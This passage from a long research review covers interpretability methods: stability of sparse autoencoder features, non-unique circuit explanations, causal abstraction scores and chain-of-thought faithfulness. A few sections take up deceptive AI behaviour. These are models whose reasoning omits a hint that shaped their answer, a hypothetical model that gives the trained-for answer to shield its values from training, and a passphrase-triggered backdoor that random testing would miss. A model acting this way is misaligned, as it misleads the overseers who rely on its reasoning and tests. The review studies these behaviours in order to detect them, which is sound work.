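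To look for such combinations, they trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four for each direction. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

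Features in large SAEs therefore often have meaningful parts. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the parts separately, because showing that would require intervening on the network.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

These results might only reflect a fault in SAEs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoids SAEs and studies networks so small that the candidate explanations can be listed. Its first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

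They searched from both ends. Starting with the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. Starting with algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that held the formulas' intermediate values, accepting only an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Neither search gave a unique answer, in four respects:

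| What is not unique | What they found in the first XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit behind a behaviour | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 536 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm that matches the network | Both formulas matched perfectly |
| The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect placements for the two formulas |

Méloux and colleagues' result is more troubling than the uncontroversial point that a network has descriptions at several levels. They fixed the behaviour and the standard of success, and still found explanations that differed in which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it. The problem doesn't depend on the unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, since a simple threshold on a neuron's activation was often enough to produce it.

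But some of the disagreements are slight. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on a second XOR network, and four passed. One of the four is equivalent to "not both, and at least one", and another is equivalent to "not (both or neither)". The same neuron represents "not both" in the first formula and "both" in the second, so the two formulas differ only in how they label its values.

Another example comes from the list of 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two first-layer neurons compute "not both" and "neither", and a neuron in the next layer could be combining them with OR or just copying "not both". The two readings give different outputs only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true, and no input produces that state. An experimenter could force the neurons into it to see which reading is right, but the search for interpretations used no interventions.

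The search that began with algorithms did use them, and some of the ambiguity remained. In the second network, either of two neurons could hold the value "at least one", and swapping either one changed the output exactly as the formula predicted.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because a network that performs more tasks has less room for alternatives. A language model performs many tasks but is also very large, and nobody knows which of these affects the number of explanations more.

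Circuits in larger networks depend on the method used to find them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied one task in a transformer with 144 attention heads and varied choices on which researchers could reasonably differ, such as how to delete a component and how finely to divide the network. On its measure of disagreement, where 0 means every analysis agreed, real circuits scored 0.27 and random sets of the same size scored 0.42. The searches found something real, but the analyst's choices also affected the result.

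### What persists when training changes

Even if one network has many explanations, some descriptions may recur across networks. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 transformer designs from scratch, most of them 50 times, with different random starting weights each time. They looked for heads that attended to the same words in each run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of the best matches was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and in the deeper layers the unstable heads tended to affect the output more than others in their layer.

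The shared store was much more stable than the heads. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more stable. A circuit may therefore fail to recur partly because of how the networks were trained.

During training, algorithms seem to last longer than the roles of the attention heads that carry them out. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the name-completion circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model kept completing names correctly using other heads.

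Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by measuring how much of the model's performance depended on each link in the circuit. The scores were generally above 50% and shifted little when heads changed roles. The larger models followed the same outline.

The models still differed in detail. Duplicate-token heads were part of the circuit in larger models but not in the 160-million-parameter model. Heads that suppress repeated words helped the Pythia models choose the right name but hurt GPT-2 small's performance. Whether these models all run "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. Tigges and colleagues studied only simple tasks and one family of models, and they think harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

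*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that resampling the test sentences changed the discovered circuits, and changed them more in larger models. Tigges and colleagues had found that larger models' circuits were steadier, but they measured change over the course of training. A better search method can remove some of the variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran its method 40 times on an image classifier, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 97% on average. This shows that the method is repeatable on one network, but not that a retrained network would have the same circuit.

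A coarser result can also be stable when the circuit isn't. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched for a circuit twice for each of two behaviours, drawing a new sample of contrasting examples each time. The two circuits shared 58% of their connections for one behaviour and 77% for the other. But the steering directions computed from them were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Each steering direction averages over many features, so it depends little on which connections the search included.

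### Features that change while their region stays the same

Researchers can also keep the network fixed and retrain only the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights and found that they shared only 30% of their features. Leask and colleagues, by contrast, found close matches for 94% of features between SAEs of the same size.

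The type of SAE probably explains part of this gap. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) compared several types on GPT-2. It called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The older type, which Leask and colleagues used on GPT-2, penalises feature activity. In one setting, 81% of its features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. In a newer type that allows exactly 64 active features at a time, 52% were stable and about 10% were unstable. But the newer type reconstructed the activations better, so consistency alone can't identify the better SAE.

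In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs of the newer type that differed only in their starting weights. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity.

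These features rarely recurred from one SAE to another, but they covered the same region of activation space. The main directions that summarised the unstable features in one SAE summarised those in another almost as well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs were dividing up the same region in different ways.

The researchers tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, confining 20 of the features to a single plane and letting the other 80 point in general directions. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs, although the SAEs did recover the plane itself. This shows that the explanation can work, but the researchers note that it may not account for every unstable feature in a real model. In GPT-2, the shared region was large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the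 whole space, so recovering it is much less informative than recovering a plane.

A control experiment gives better evidence that recurrence is meaningful. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of that network's features could still score well, so a high-scoring description is not evidence that a feature is one of the network's parts.

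Some instability may come from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that SAEs trained on a small arithmetic transformer stopped improving their reconstructions after about 20 passes through the data but kept becoming more alike for over 1,000. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, however, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even with more training.

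### Comparing networks without interpreting them

If many algorithms fit one network, it is hard to tell whether two networks work the same way by comparing an interpretation of each. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require stating either interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

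To apply this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't contribute to the task, which should leave its interpretation intact. They then measure how closely a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an interpretation, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants. With $p$ standing for the share of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant, the score is

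$$1 - |2p - 1| .$$

It is 1 if a network is closer to its own variant half the time, and 0 if it always is.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks for which they knew the answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, and built 100 networks for each program. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. Networks that ran the same program scored high. The average was 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The sorting programs are thus partly alike, and whether two of them are "the same" depends on how much detail counts. In Sun and Toneva's theory, an interpretation always belongs to a chosen level of abstraction, because without one the definition of equivalence breaks down.

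On name completion, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier studies of their circuits. If such results hold up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. But the Pythia models also share their training data, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. The method also requires researchers to know which parts don't matter, so they must first find a circuit, which is itself an uncertain process.

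### Choosing a size, seeking better parts, or testing the level

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, the size that best detected a property with a single feature varied between datasets. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The case for choosing by task would be stronger if the best size still varied after SAEs had improved, and weaker if one decomposition did best on every task.

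Other researchers think the field should look for better parts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, want features to match concepts one to one. An SAE with too few features must miss or merge concepts, and one with too many must duplicate concepts or leave features unused. They found that in existing SAEs, the features that contribute most to the activations are harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

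*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes small changes to the design and training of SAEs that make them more stable and more accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features that recurred most often across many SAEs and built a new SAE from them, with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues want researchers to routinely report consistency between runs.

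This programme would succeed if SAEs of different sizes and designs converged on the same features, and interventions showed that the network uses those features as units. So far, most of the improvement concerns repeated runs of one design at one size. Zhang and Wang's standard also doesn't remove the choice of level. Under it, the right number of features depends on a list of concepts, and they say someone has to decide how detailed those concepts are.

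Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose treating the level of abstraction as a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. Neuroscientists made a similar mistake when they attributed object recognition to single cells that respond to faces, before turning to patterns across many cells. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can still tell from the population's activity which task an animal is doing after they exclude every individually selective neuron.

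Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the computation survives in the rest of the population, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons can explain the behaviour. The researcher should then look for what stays the same across training runs or models, and revise the level if the parts change but their organisation doesn't. Vilas and colleagues, who also drew on neuroscience, had already called for explanations that connect several levels and pass several kinds of test.

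This proposal fits the evidence best because it allows for both the persistent name-completion algorithm and the changing heads. To support it properly, researchers would need to show that a description found in some networks predicts the effects of interventions in retrained ones. Showing that the description persists isn't enough, because coarser descriptions persist more easily, and a record of only inputs and outputs would persist best.

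Some questions also concern features specific to one network. For example, someone who wanted to disable name completion in one of He and colleagues' ten Pythia models would have to find the attention heads responsible for it in that model.

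## What to do when two levels of explanation disagree

If a network has no single correct decomposition, researchers will keep describing it at several levels, and two of the descriptions will eventually seem to disagree. They are often compatible and may answer different questions. For example, a probe may be able to read a property from the activations even though changing that property has no effect on the output.

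The two explanations may also hold under different conditions. For example, the three-step account of name completion conflicts with GPT-2 small's behaviour only when it is applied to sentences that repeat both names.

Two descriptions contradict each other only when they predict the result of the same intervention, under conditions that both cover, and their predictions differ by more than the errors each one allows. At least one description is then false, and running the intervention on the network can show which.

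### Information that is present but unused

Hu and colleagues distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much a property matters for the model's behaviour. Similarly, neuroscientists can read an object's category from activity across much of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

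To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher can erase that property from the activations and see whether the output changes. The finding about probe accuracy comes from a 2021 study that ran this test, called amnesic probing, on language models.

A negative result also applies only to the inputs tested, since a network may not use a property in those sentences but use it elsewhere. For example, a deception probe might respond because the model is processing a story about a liar. If an intervention showed that this signal has no effect on the model's own honesty, the probe's reading would not be wrong. It would be detecting deception in the story, when a safety researcher wanted to detect dishonesty by the model.

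### How a model adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to work out 36 + 59. One makes a rough estimate and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other deals only with last digits. In it, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the paths give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

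The model's explanation is fine as a description of how someone could check the sum. It conflicts with the traced circuit only as an account of how the network reached its answer. The model answered in one word, with no written steps to rely on, and produced the explanation afterwards. The researchers point out that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a different process from learning to add.

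An intervention could decide between the two accounts. Suppose an experimenter replaces the last-digit signal for 6 + 9 with the one for 1 + 2 and changes nothing else. If the model uses the school method, the last digit becomes 3 and there is nothing to carry, so the answer should be 83. If it uses the traced circuit, the last digit still becomes 3 but the estimate stays near 92, so the answer should be 93.

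Anthropic's researchers ran a similar swap on a different task that uses the same signal, predicting the year in which a journal published its 36th volume. When they replaced the signal for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the model uses the signal, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because both sums carry a 1 and the school method would also give 1998. The tracing is better evidence against carrying, because it shows that the model makes its rough estimate without first working out the last digit.

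### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought is written before the model answers, so the model can use it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the chain of thought reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one of the options, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

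Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 runs the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched the reasoning for telltale words and counted any match as an acknowledgement, then passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The results for half of the models, starting with the one on which the two measures differed most, were:

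| Model | Acknowledged the hint (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged the hint (word search and panel) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The two measures differed most for the professor hint, where they gave 53.9% and 97.3% across all the models. Much of this gap probably arises because a word search detects whether the reasoning mentions the professor, while the judge assesses whether it relies on the professor's opinion. The results also depend on which text one searches. Words associated with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

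DeepSeek-R1's score of 74.8% is almost twice the original 39%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge can change the score greatly. On another set of R1's answers, the score was close to the original when Claude 3 Opus was the judge and far higher when the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same answers. Young's hints were also all wrong, and models tend to acknowledge wrong hints more often than correct ones, so these rates may overstate how often models acknowledge correct hints.

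Suppose that the reasoning really doesn't mention the hint. It could be a story that has nothing to do with how the network chose its answer, or it could be an incomplete record of reasoning that the hint did shape. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran an experiment that helps to distinguish these. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer to question $x$ after writing reasoning $c$. Adding the hint changes the question to $x_h$ and leads the model to write $c_h$ instead. Averaged over many questions, the hint has two effects:

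$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\,].$$

The researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with it. If that reasoning did not affect the model's answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

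With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. Reasoning that never mentioned the professor still carried some of the hint's influence. The direct effect was usually larger when the answer appeared in the question's metadata, which fits the idea that the reasoning justifies an answer already chosen, but the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the answer. In a bigger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

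The model Zaman and Srivastava used to find acknowledgements of the hint detected only 31% of them, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint did mention it. They repeated two of their other tests on reasoning without any hint words, and the findings still held.

They also sampled many answers to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples acknowledged it was close to 90% for one model, and they take this as a sign that single samples are incomplete. But a model that acknowledged the hint at random in 13% of its answers would reach about the same figure, since $1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89$. They reply that if acknowledgement were random, the chance should grow similarly with more samples for the other hints, yet it stayed almost flat in the small models. Random acknowledgement at a very low rate would also give an almost flat curve,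 so the separation of direct and indirect effects is the better evidence.

Researchers can partly measure the validity range of a chain of thought. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, chose maths questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser. For each clue, METR measured how likely the model was to decipher it without writing anything down.

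When that probability was 1% or less, the model had to work out the clue in writing. Among 21,272 such runs, the researchers found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard was lenient, because a model that showed the right calculation passed even if it claimed to have seen it in a dream. Under a stricter standard that required models to acknowledge the clue, they weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues.

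Someone can therefore measure how well a model does without written reasoning before relying on its chain of thought. But the result holds only for the model measured. As models learn to do more without written reasoning, more tasks will fall outside the range. METR also used an unusual prompt to get models to rely on the clues, and worried that the prompt might have made the models more likely to mention the clues.

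An incomplete chain of thought may still be enough to answer a narrower question. METR had another model, o3, read each solution without seeing the clue and decide whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

### A line of reasoning that a model seems to reject

A chain of thought can also conflict with the answer that follows it. For example, a model in training might consider giving the answer that training rewards instead of the one it believes is right, reasoning that this would keep training from removing its honesty. It might then appear to reject the idea but give the rewarded answer anyway.

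The idea may have driven the choice even though the model seemed to reject it. Or the model may have given the expected answer for another reason, such as similar answers having earned it rewards. One could rerun the episode many times from the same point, with and without the passage about honesty. If deleting the passage made the expected answer rarer, the passage was part of the cause. If deleting it made no difference, the idea might still be present in the activations, so one could then tell the model that its answer won't affect its training. That would remove the reason to protect its honesty but leave a habit of giving expected answers largely intact.

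A broader test of whether models protect their goals from training could show how common the tendency is, but a low rate wouldn't establish why the model gave this answer.

### Activations described in words

Researchers can also have a language model describe activations in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues discuss Patchscopes, in which a model explains its own intermediate activations, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe activations. A natural language autoencoder adds a check by turning an activation vector into text, then trying to rebuild the vector from the text alone.

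A good reconstruction shows that the text carries much of the vector's information, but individual statements can still be false. The model that writes the text might add a plausible detail that the rebuilding step ignores. A researcher could check for this by deleting or reversing one statement at a time. If the reconstruction doesn't get worse, its quality is no evidence for that statement. A more direct check is to describe activations from prompts whose content is known and count the false statements. Even a true statement may concern information that the network doesn't use, so any claim about what caused an answer also needs to be tested with an intervention.

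### Finding the assumption to drop

Engineers had similar trouble with simplified models of machines. *Reasoning About Assumptions in Graphs of Models* (Addanki, Cremonini and Penberthy, 1989) arranges the models of a physical domain in a graph, where each node is a model and each edge lists the assumptions that change between the two models it connects. In Weld's *Approximation Reformulations* (1990), a program switches to another model if the current one's predictions differ seriously from the machine's behavior.

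The error itself can help to choose the move. Weld (1992), in *Automatic Selection of Bounding Abstractions*, considers a set of moving parts with and without friction. As the friction coefficient $\mu$ approaches zero, the predictions of the detailed model approach those of the frictionless one. In the detailed model, more friction means a lower speed $v$:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial \mu} < 0 .$$

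The frictionless model predicts speeds that are too high. If the real parts move more slowly than predicted, the assumption of no friction may be the cause. If they move faster, adding friction would make the error worse, so the program should check other assumptions.

Knowing the direction of an error also makes a coarse model safer to use. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether $x$ is greater than $y$, and the coarse model underestimates $x$ and overestimates $y$. If $x$ is still greater in the coarse model, it must also be greater in the detailed one. Otherwise, the engineer needs more detail to tell. Gross and colleagues' proofs about tiny transformers can be used in the same way. A proof that a network is at least 70% accurate settles whether it is right at least 60% of the time, but not whether it is right 90% of the time.

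Researchers could adapt this approach to trained networks, although what follows is an argument from the engineering work and not a tested method:

1. Write down each description's query, validity range, prediction and error rate.
2. If the queries differ or the ranges don't overlap, keep both descriptions.
3. Otherwise, find an intervention on which the predictions differ by more than the stated errors, and run it on the network.
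4. Restore what the failed description left out, one omission at a time, and see which ones move its prediction towards the result.
5. Test the repaired description on inputs and interventions that played no part in the repair.

Restoring an omission by degrees would reveal the direction of its effect. If an explanation treats a component as constant, an experimenter can start with the component's average output $\bar a$ and gradually bring back its real output $a$:

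$$a_\lambda = \bar a + \lambda\,(a-\bar a).$$

At $\lambda=0$ the component behaves as the explanation assumes, and at $\lambda=1$ it behaves as it does in the network. For example, the isolated name-completion circuit favours the right name too strongly when both names repeat, so the possible causes of the disagreement are omitted parts that weaken this preference as $\lambda$ rises.

Weld's theorem guarantees the direction of the effect only near the simple model and gives no way to calculate how near. In a network, the effect could reverse before $\lambda$ reaches 1, or depend on which other parts the experimenter has restored. Many components could also be responsible for the disagreement. GPT-2 small has 118 attention heads outside the circuit, as well as its MLP layers, and nobody has labelled them with the assumptions they would correct.

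### When other parts compensate

The procedure can also fail at the third step, because the rest of the network responds to an intervention. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda (2024) in which later components partly made up for deleted attention heads, by amounts that varied from input to input. This is called self-repair. If a head contributes $d$ to the right answer's logit and later parts add $r$ when it is gone, deleting it lowers the logit by only

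$$d-r .$$

A small drop could mean that the head does little, or that it does a lot but other parts make up for its loss. Deleting all of GPT-2 small's name movers, for instance, had little effect.

An experimenter can separate the two quantities much as Zaman and Srivastava separated the effects of a hint. Deleting the head while holding all later components at their usual values gives $d$, and deleting it while letting them respond gives $d-r$. These are measurements of different effects, so an account based on one doesn't contradict an account based on the other. The first is useful for understanding what the head does in the working network, and the second for predicting whether deleting the head will disable a behaviour. Holding the later components fixed may also put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

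Interventions can exaggerate a part's importance too. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had upset other regions that depended on the silenced one. A network with fixed weights can't recover with time, although further training after a deletion might produce a similar recovery.

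Two parts may also be able to replace each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a region that mice use to plan movements, its activity quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Deleting heads together could expose the same arrangement in a network, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads, 487,344 sets of three, and many more larger sets, so a researcher needs some idea beforehand of which parts could replace each other. Until the researcher has tested for such replacements, finding that a deletion has no effect isn't enough to reject a description in which the deleted part is important.

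## How to check that a coarse explanation is faithful

When two explanations of a network disagree, an experiment can show which one is wrong. More often, researchers have a single explanation that fits everything they have seen, and need to know whether it would pass a harder test. There are many scores for this, but researchers rarely have a known correct explanation of a trained network to check the scores against.

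### Testing the scores on systems people understand

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using ten systems that already have an accepted simple explanation. One is a box of colliding gas particles, which the gas laws describe. Another is a population of individual predators and prey, for which the Lotka–Volterra equations track only the totals. A third is the processor that Jonas and Kording studied, described by its logic gates or its instructions instead of its transistors. The only transformer has weights that a compiler produced from a short program, so the program is a correct explanation by construction.

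For each system, the researchers also made broken explanations and calculated more than thirty scores for the correct and broken versions. They wanted a score that was at most 0.10 after scaling for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. Most scores did badly. Several were high even for correct explanations, and others applied to only a few of the systems. Scores based on interventions were best at separating correct explanations from broken ones.

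Six smaller tests show why matching the right outputs isn't enough for an explanation. In one, the real system takes an input $x$, computes $m = 2x$ and outputs $m + 3$. In the broken explanation, $m = 3x$ and the output is $\tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Both give $2x + 3$ for every input, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that change the output as predicted, doesn't reveal the explanation's two mistakes either. Suppose a researcher copies in the value of $m$ from a run with $x = 5$. In the real system $m$ becomes 10, and in the explanation it becomes 15, but both output 13. The mistakes cancel out, just as they do without a swap. To expose them, the researcher can set $m$ to the same number in both. If $m$ is 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

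Méloux and colleagues compared IIA with their own score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), in a full version and a version that leaves alone the parts an explanation omits:

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE, omitted parts left alone | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted resource affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Found |
| An omitted backup path can change the output | Missed | Missed | Found |
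| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step compensates | Missed | Found | Found |
| A side effect appears as a cause of the output | Found | Found | Found |
| The explanation is wrong about an internal state that no input produces | Found | Found | Found |
| A real cause of the output appears as a side effect | Missed | Found | Found |

The IIA results in the last two rows are odd. If the swapped values come from real runs, as they usually do, a swap should reveal the error in the last row but can't reveal the one in the row above. These two results may therefore depend on how the researchers implemented IIA. The first three failures are more general, because ordinary swaps don't touch omitted parts and IIA checks only the output.

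### The Causal Abstraction Error

The CAE is the average difference between what the explanation predicts after an intervention and what the detailed system does. In the earlier notation for causal abstraction, where $L_i$ and $H_{\omega(i)}$ are the detailed and simple models after matching interventions and $\tau$ is the abstraction map,

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),\ \tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))\big)\Big].$$

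$D$ measures how far apart the two results are, for example by their squared difference. The average also runs over inputs if the system has any. A single intervention can set several variables at once, which helps reveal causes that act only in combination.

Some of the interventions scramble the parts that the explanation omits. The simple model has no counterpart for them, so its prediction stays the same. If the real output changes, the omitted parts matter and the score rises. In the test with the backup path, the real output is "$m$, or exactly one of $a$ and $b$". Normally $a$ and $b$ are equal, so the explanation that omits them predicts the output perfectly. When the experimenter sets each at random, they differ half the time, and the prediction is then wrong whenever $m$ is false.

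The full CAE found all six errors, and for most of the systems about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish a broken explanation from a correct one almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulation is noisier. But only two of the ten main systems, a logic circuit and a gene network, had any omitted parts, so the others couldn't be used to test the CAE's main innovation. In the test with the unreachable state, scrambling raised the score of the correct explanation as well as the broken one, which made the broken one harder to spot.

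Méloux and colleagues also point out that the CAE takes the abstraction map as given. Someone could still choose a map complicated enough to make a bad explanation pass. This is the non-linear representation dilemma again. None of the ten systems is a trained network. GPT-2 small needs much of what lies outside the name-completion circuit to process the sentence at all, so filling those parts with random numbers would probably ruin the output however good the circuit description was.

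### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a test that researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, avoids this problem by using only activations from real inputs. As Barez and colleagues explain, the experimenter replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same, as it should if the hypothesis is correct. Most interchange interventions, by contrast, are expected to change the behaviour.

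Suppose the claim is that, in the name-completion task, the S-inhibition heads pass along only which name occurred twice. Then swapping their activations on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with those on the same sentence beginning "When John and Mary" should not affect the model's preference for Mary, because John is the repeated name in both. But these heads also pass along the position where the name first occurred, which differs between the two sentences. The swap should therefore weaken the preference for Mary, which would show that the claim is incomplete.

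A more detailed hypothesis treats fewer inputs as equivalent, so it allows fewer activation swaps and its test is easier to pass. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere gets a perfect score, because the experimenter can replace each activation only with itself. A coarse explanation that keeps 80% of the behaviour may therefore have passed a harder test than a fine one that keeps 95%. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically account for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, but a reader also needs to know which swaps the hypothesis allowed to interpret such a figure.

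### How many trials a rare error takes

All these tests rely on sampling, so they can miss rare errors. Méloux and colleagues measured how many interventions it takes to detect such an error, using transformers compiled to rank the numbers in a list. Their broken explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one of every $\ell$ lists of length $\ell$. The number of interventions needed rose in proportion to $\ell$, as they had calculated. They conclude that this number depends on how rare the error is, not on the depth or width of the network.

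If an explanation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random trials all miss the error is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

It takes about 30,000 trials to find an error that occurs on one input in 10,000. If that many trials turn up no error, they show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about one in 10,000. An error that rare could still occur many times a day with a widely used model.

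A failure that depends on a particular cue can be far rarer than this. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a passphrase of five arbitrary tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a random string of five would match about once in $3\times10^{23}$ attempts, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. The average score would miss such a rare failure too. If differences range from 0 to 1, an explanation that is completely wrong on one input in 10,000 and perfect on the rest has a CAE of 0.0001, far below the 0.10 that Méloux and colleagues accept for a correct explanation.

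Intervening on the internal variable that the cue would affect can reduce the amount of testing needed. In the test with the unreachable state, a variable can take the values 0 to 3, but inputs produce only 0 or 2, and the explanation is wrong about 1. Ordinary inputs would never expose this error, but setting the variable at random exposes it about one time in four. However, the experimenter has to know which variable to set, and some of the errors found this way will concern states that never arise in use.

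Another way is to search deliberately for counterexamples, guided by past failures or the network's gradients. Suppose that 30% of the trials come from a search that finds a failure once in every 100 attempts. Each trial then has about a 0.3% chance of finding one, so roughly 1,000 trials are enough instead of 30,000. The reduction depends on how good the search is. If the search finds nothing, there may be no failures, or it may have looked in the wrong places, so only the random trials give a limit on the error rate. Proofs like Gross and colleagues' cover every input without sampling, but so far only for tiny networks.

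### Guarantees that survive looking at the results

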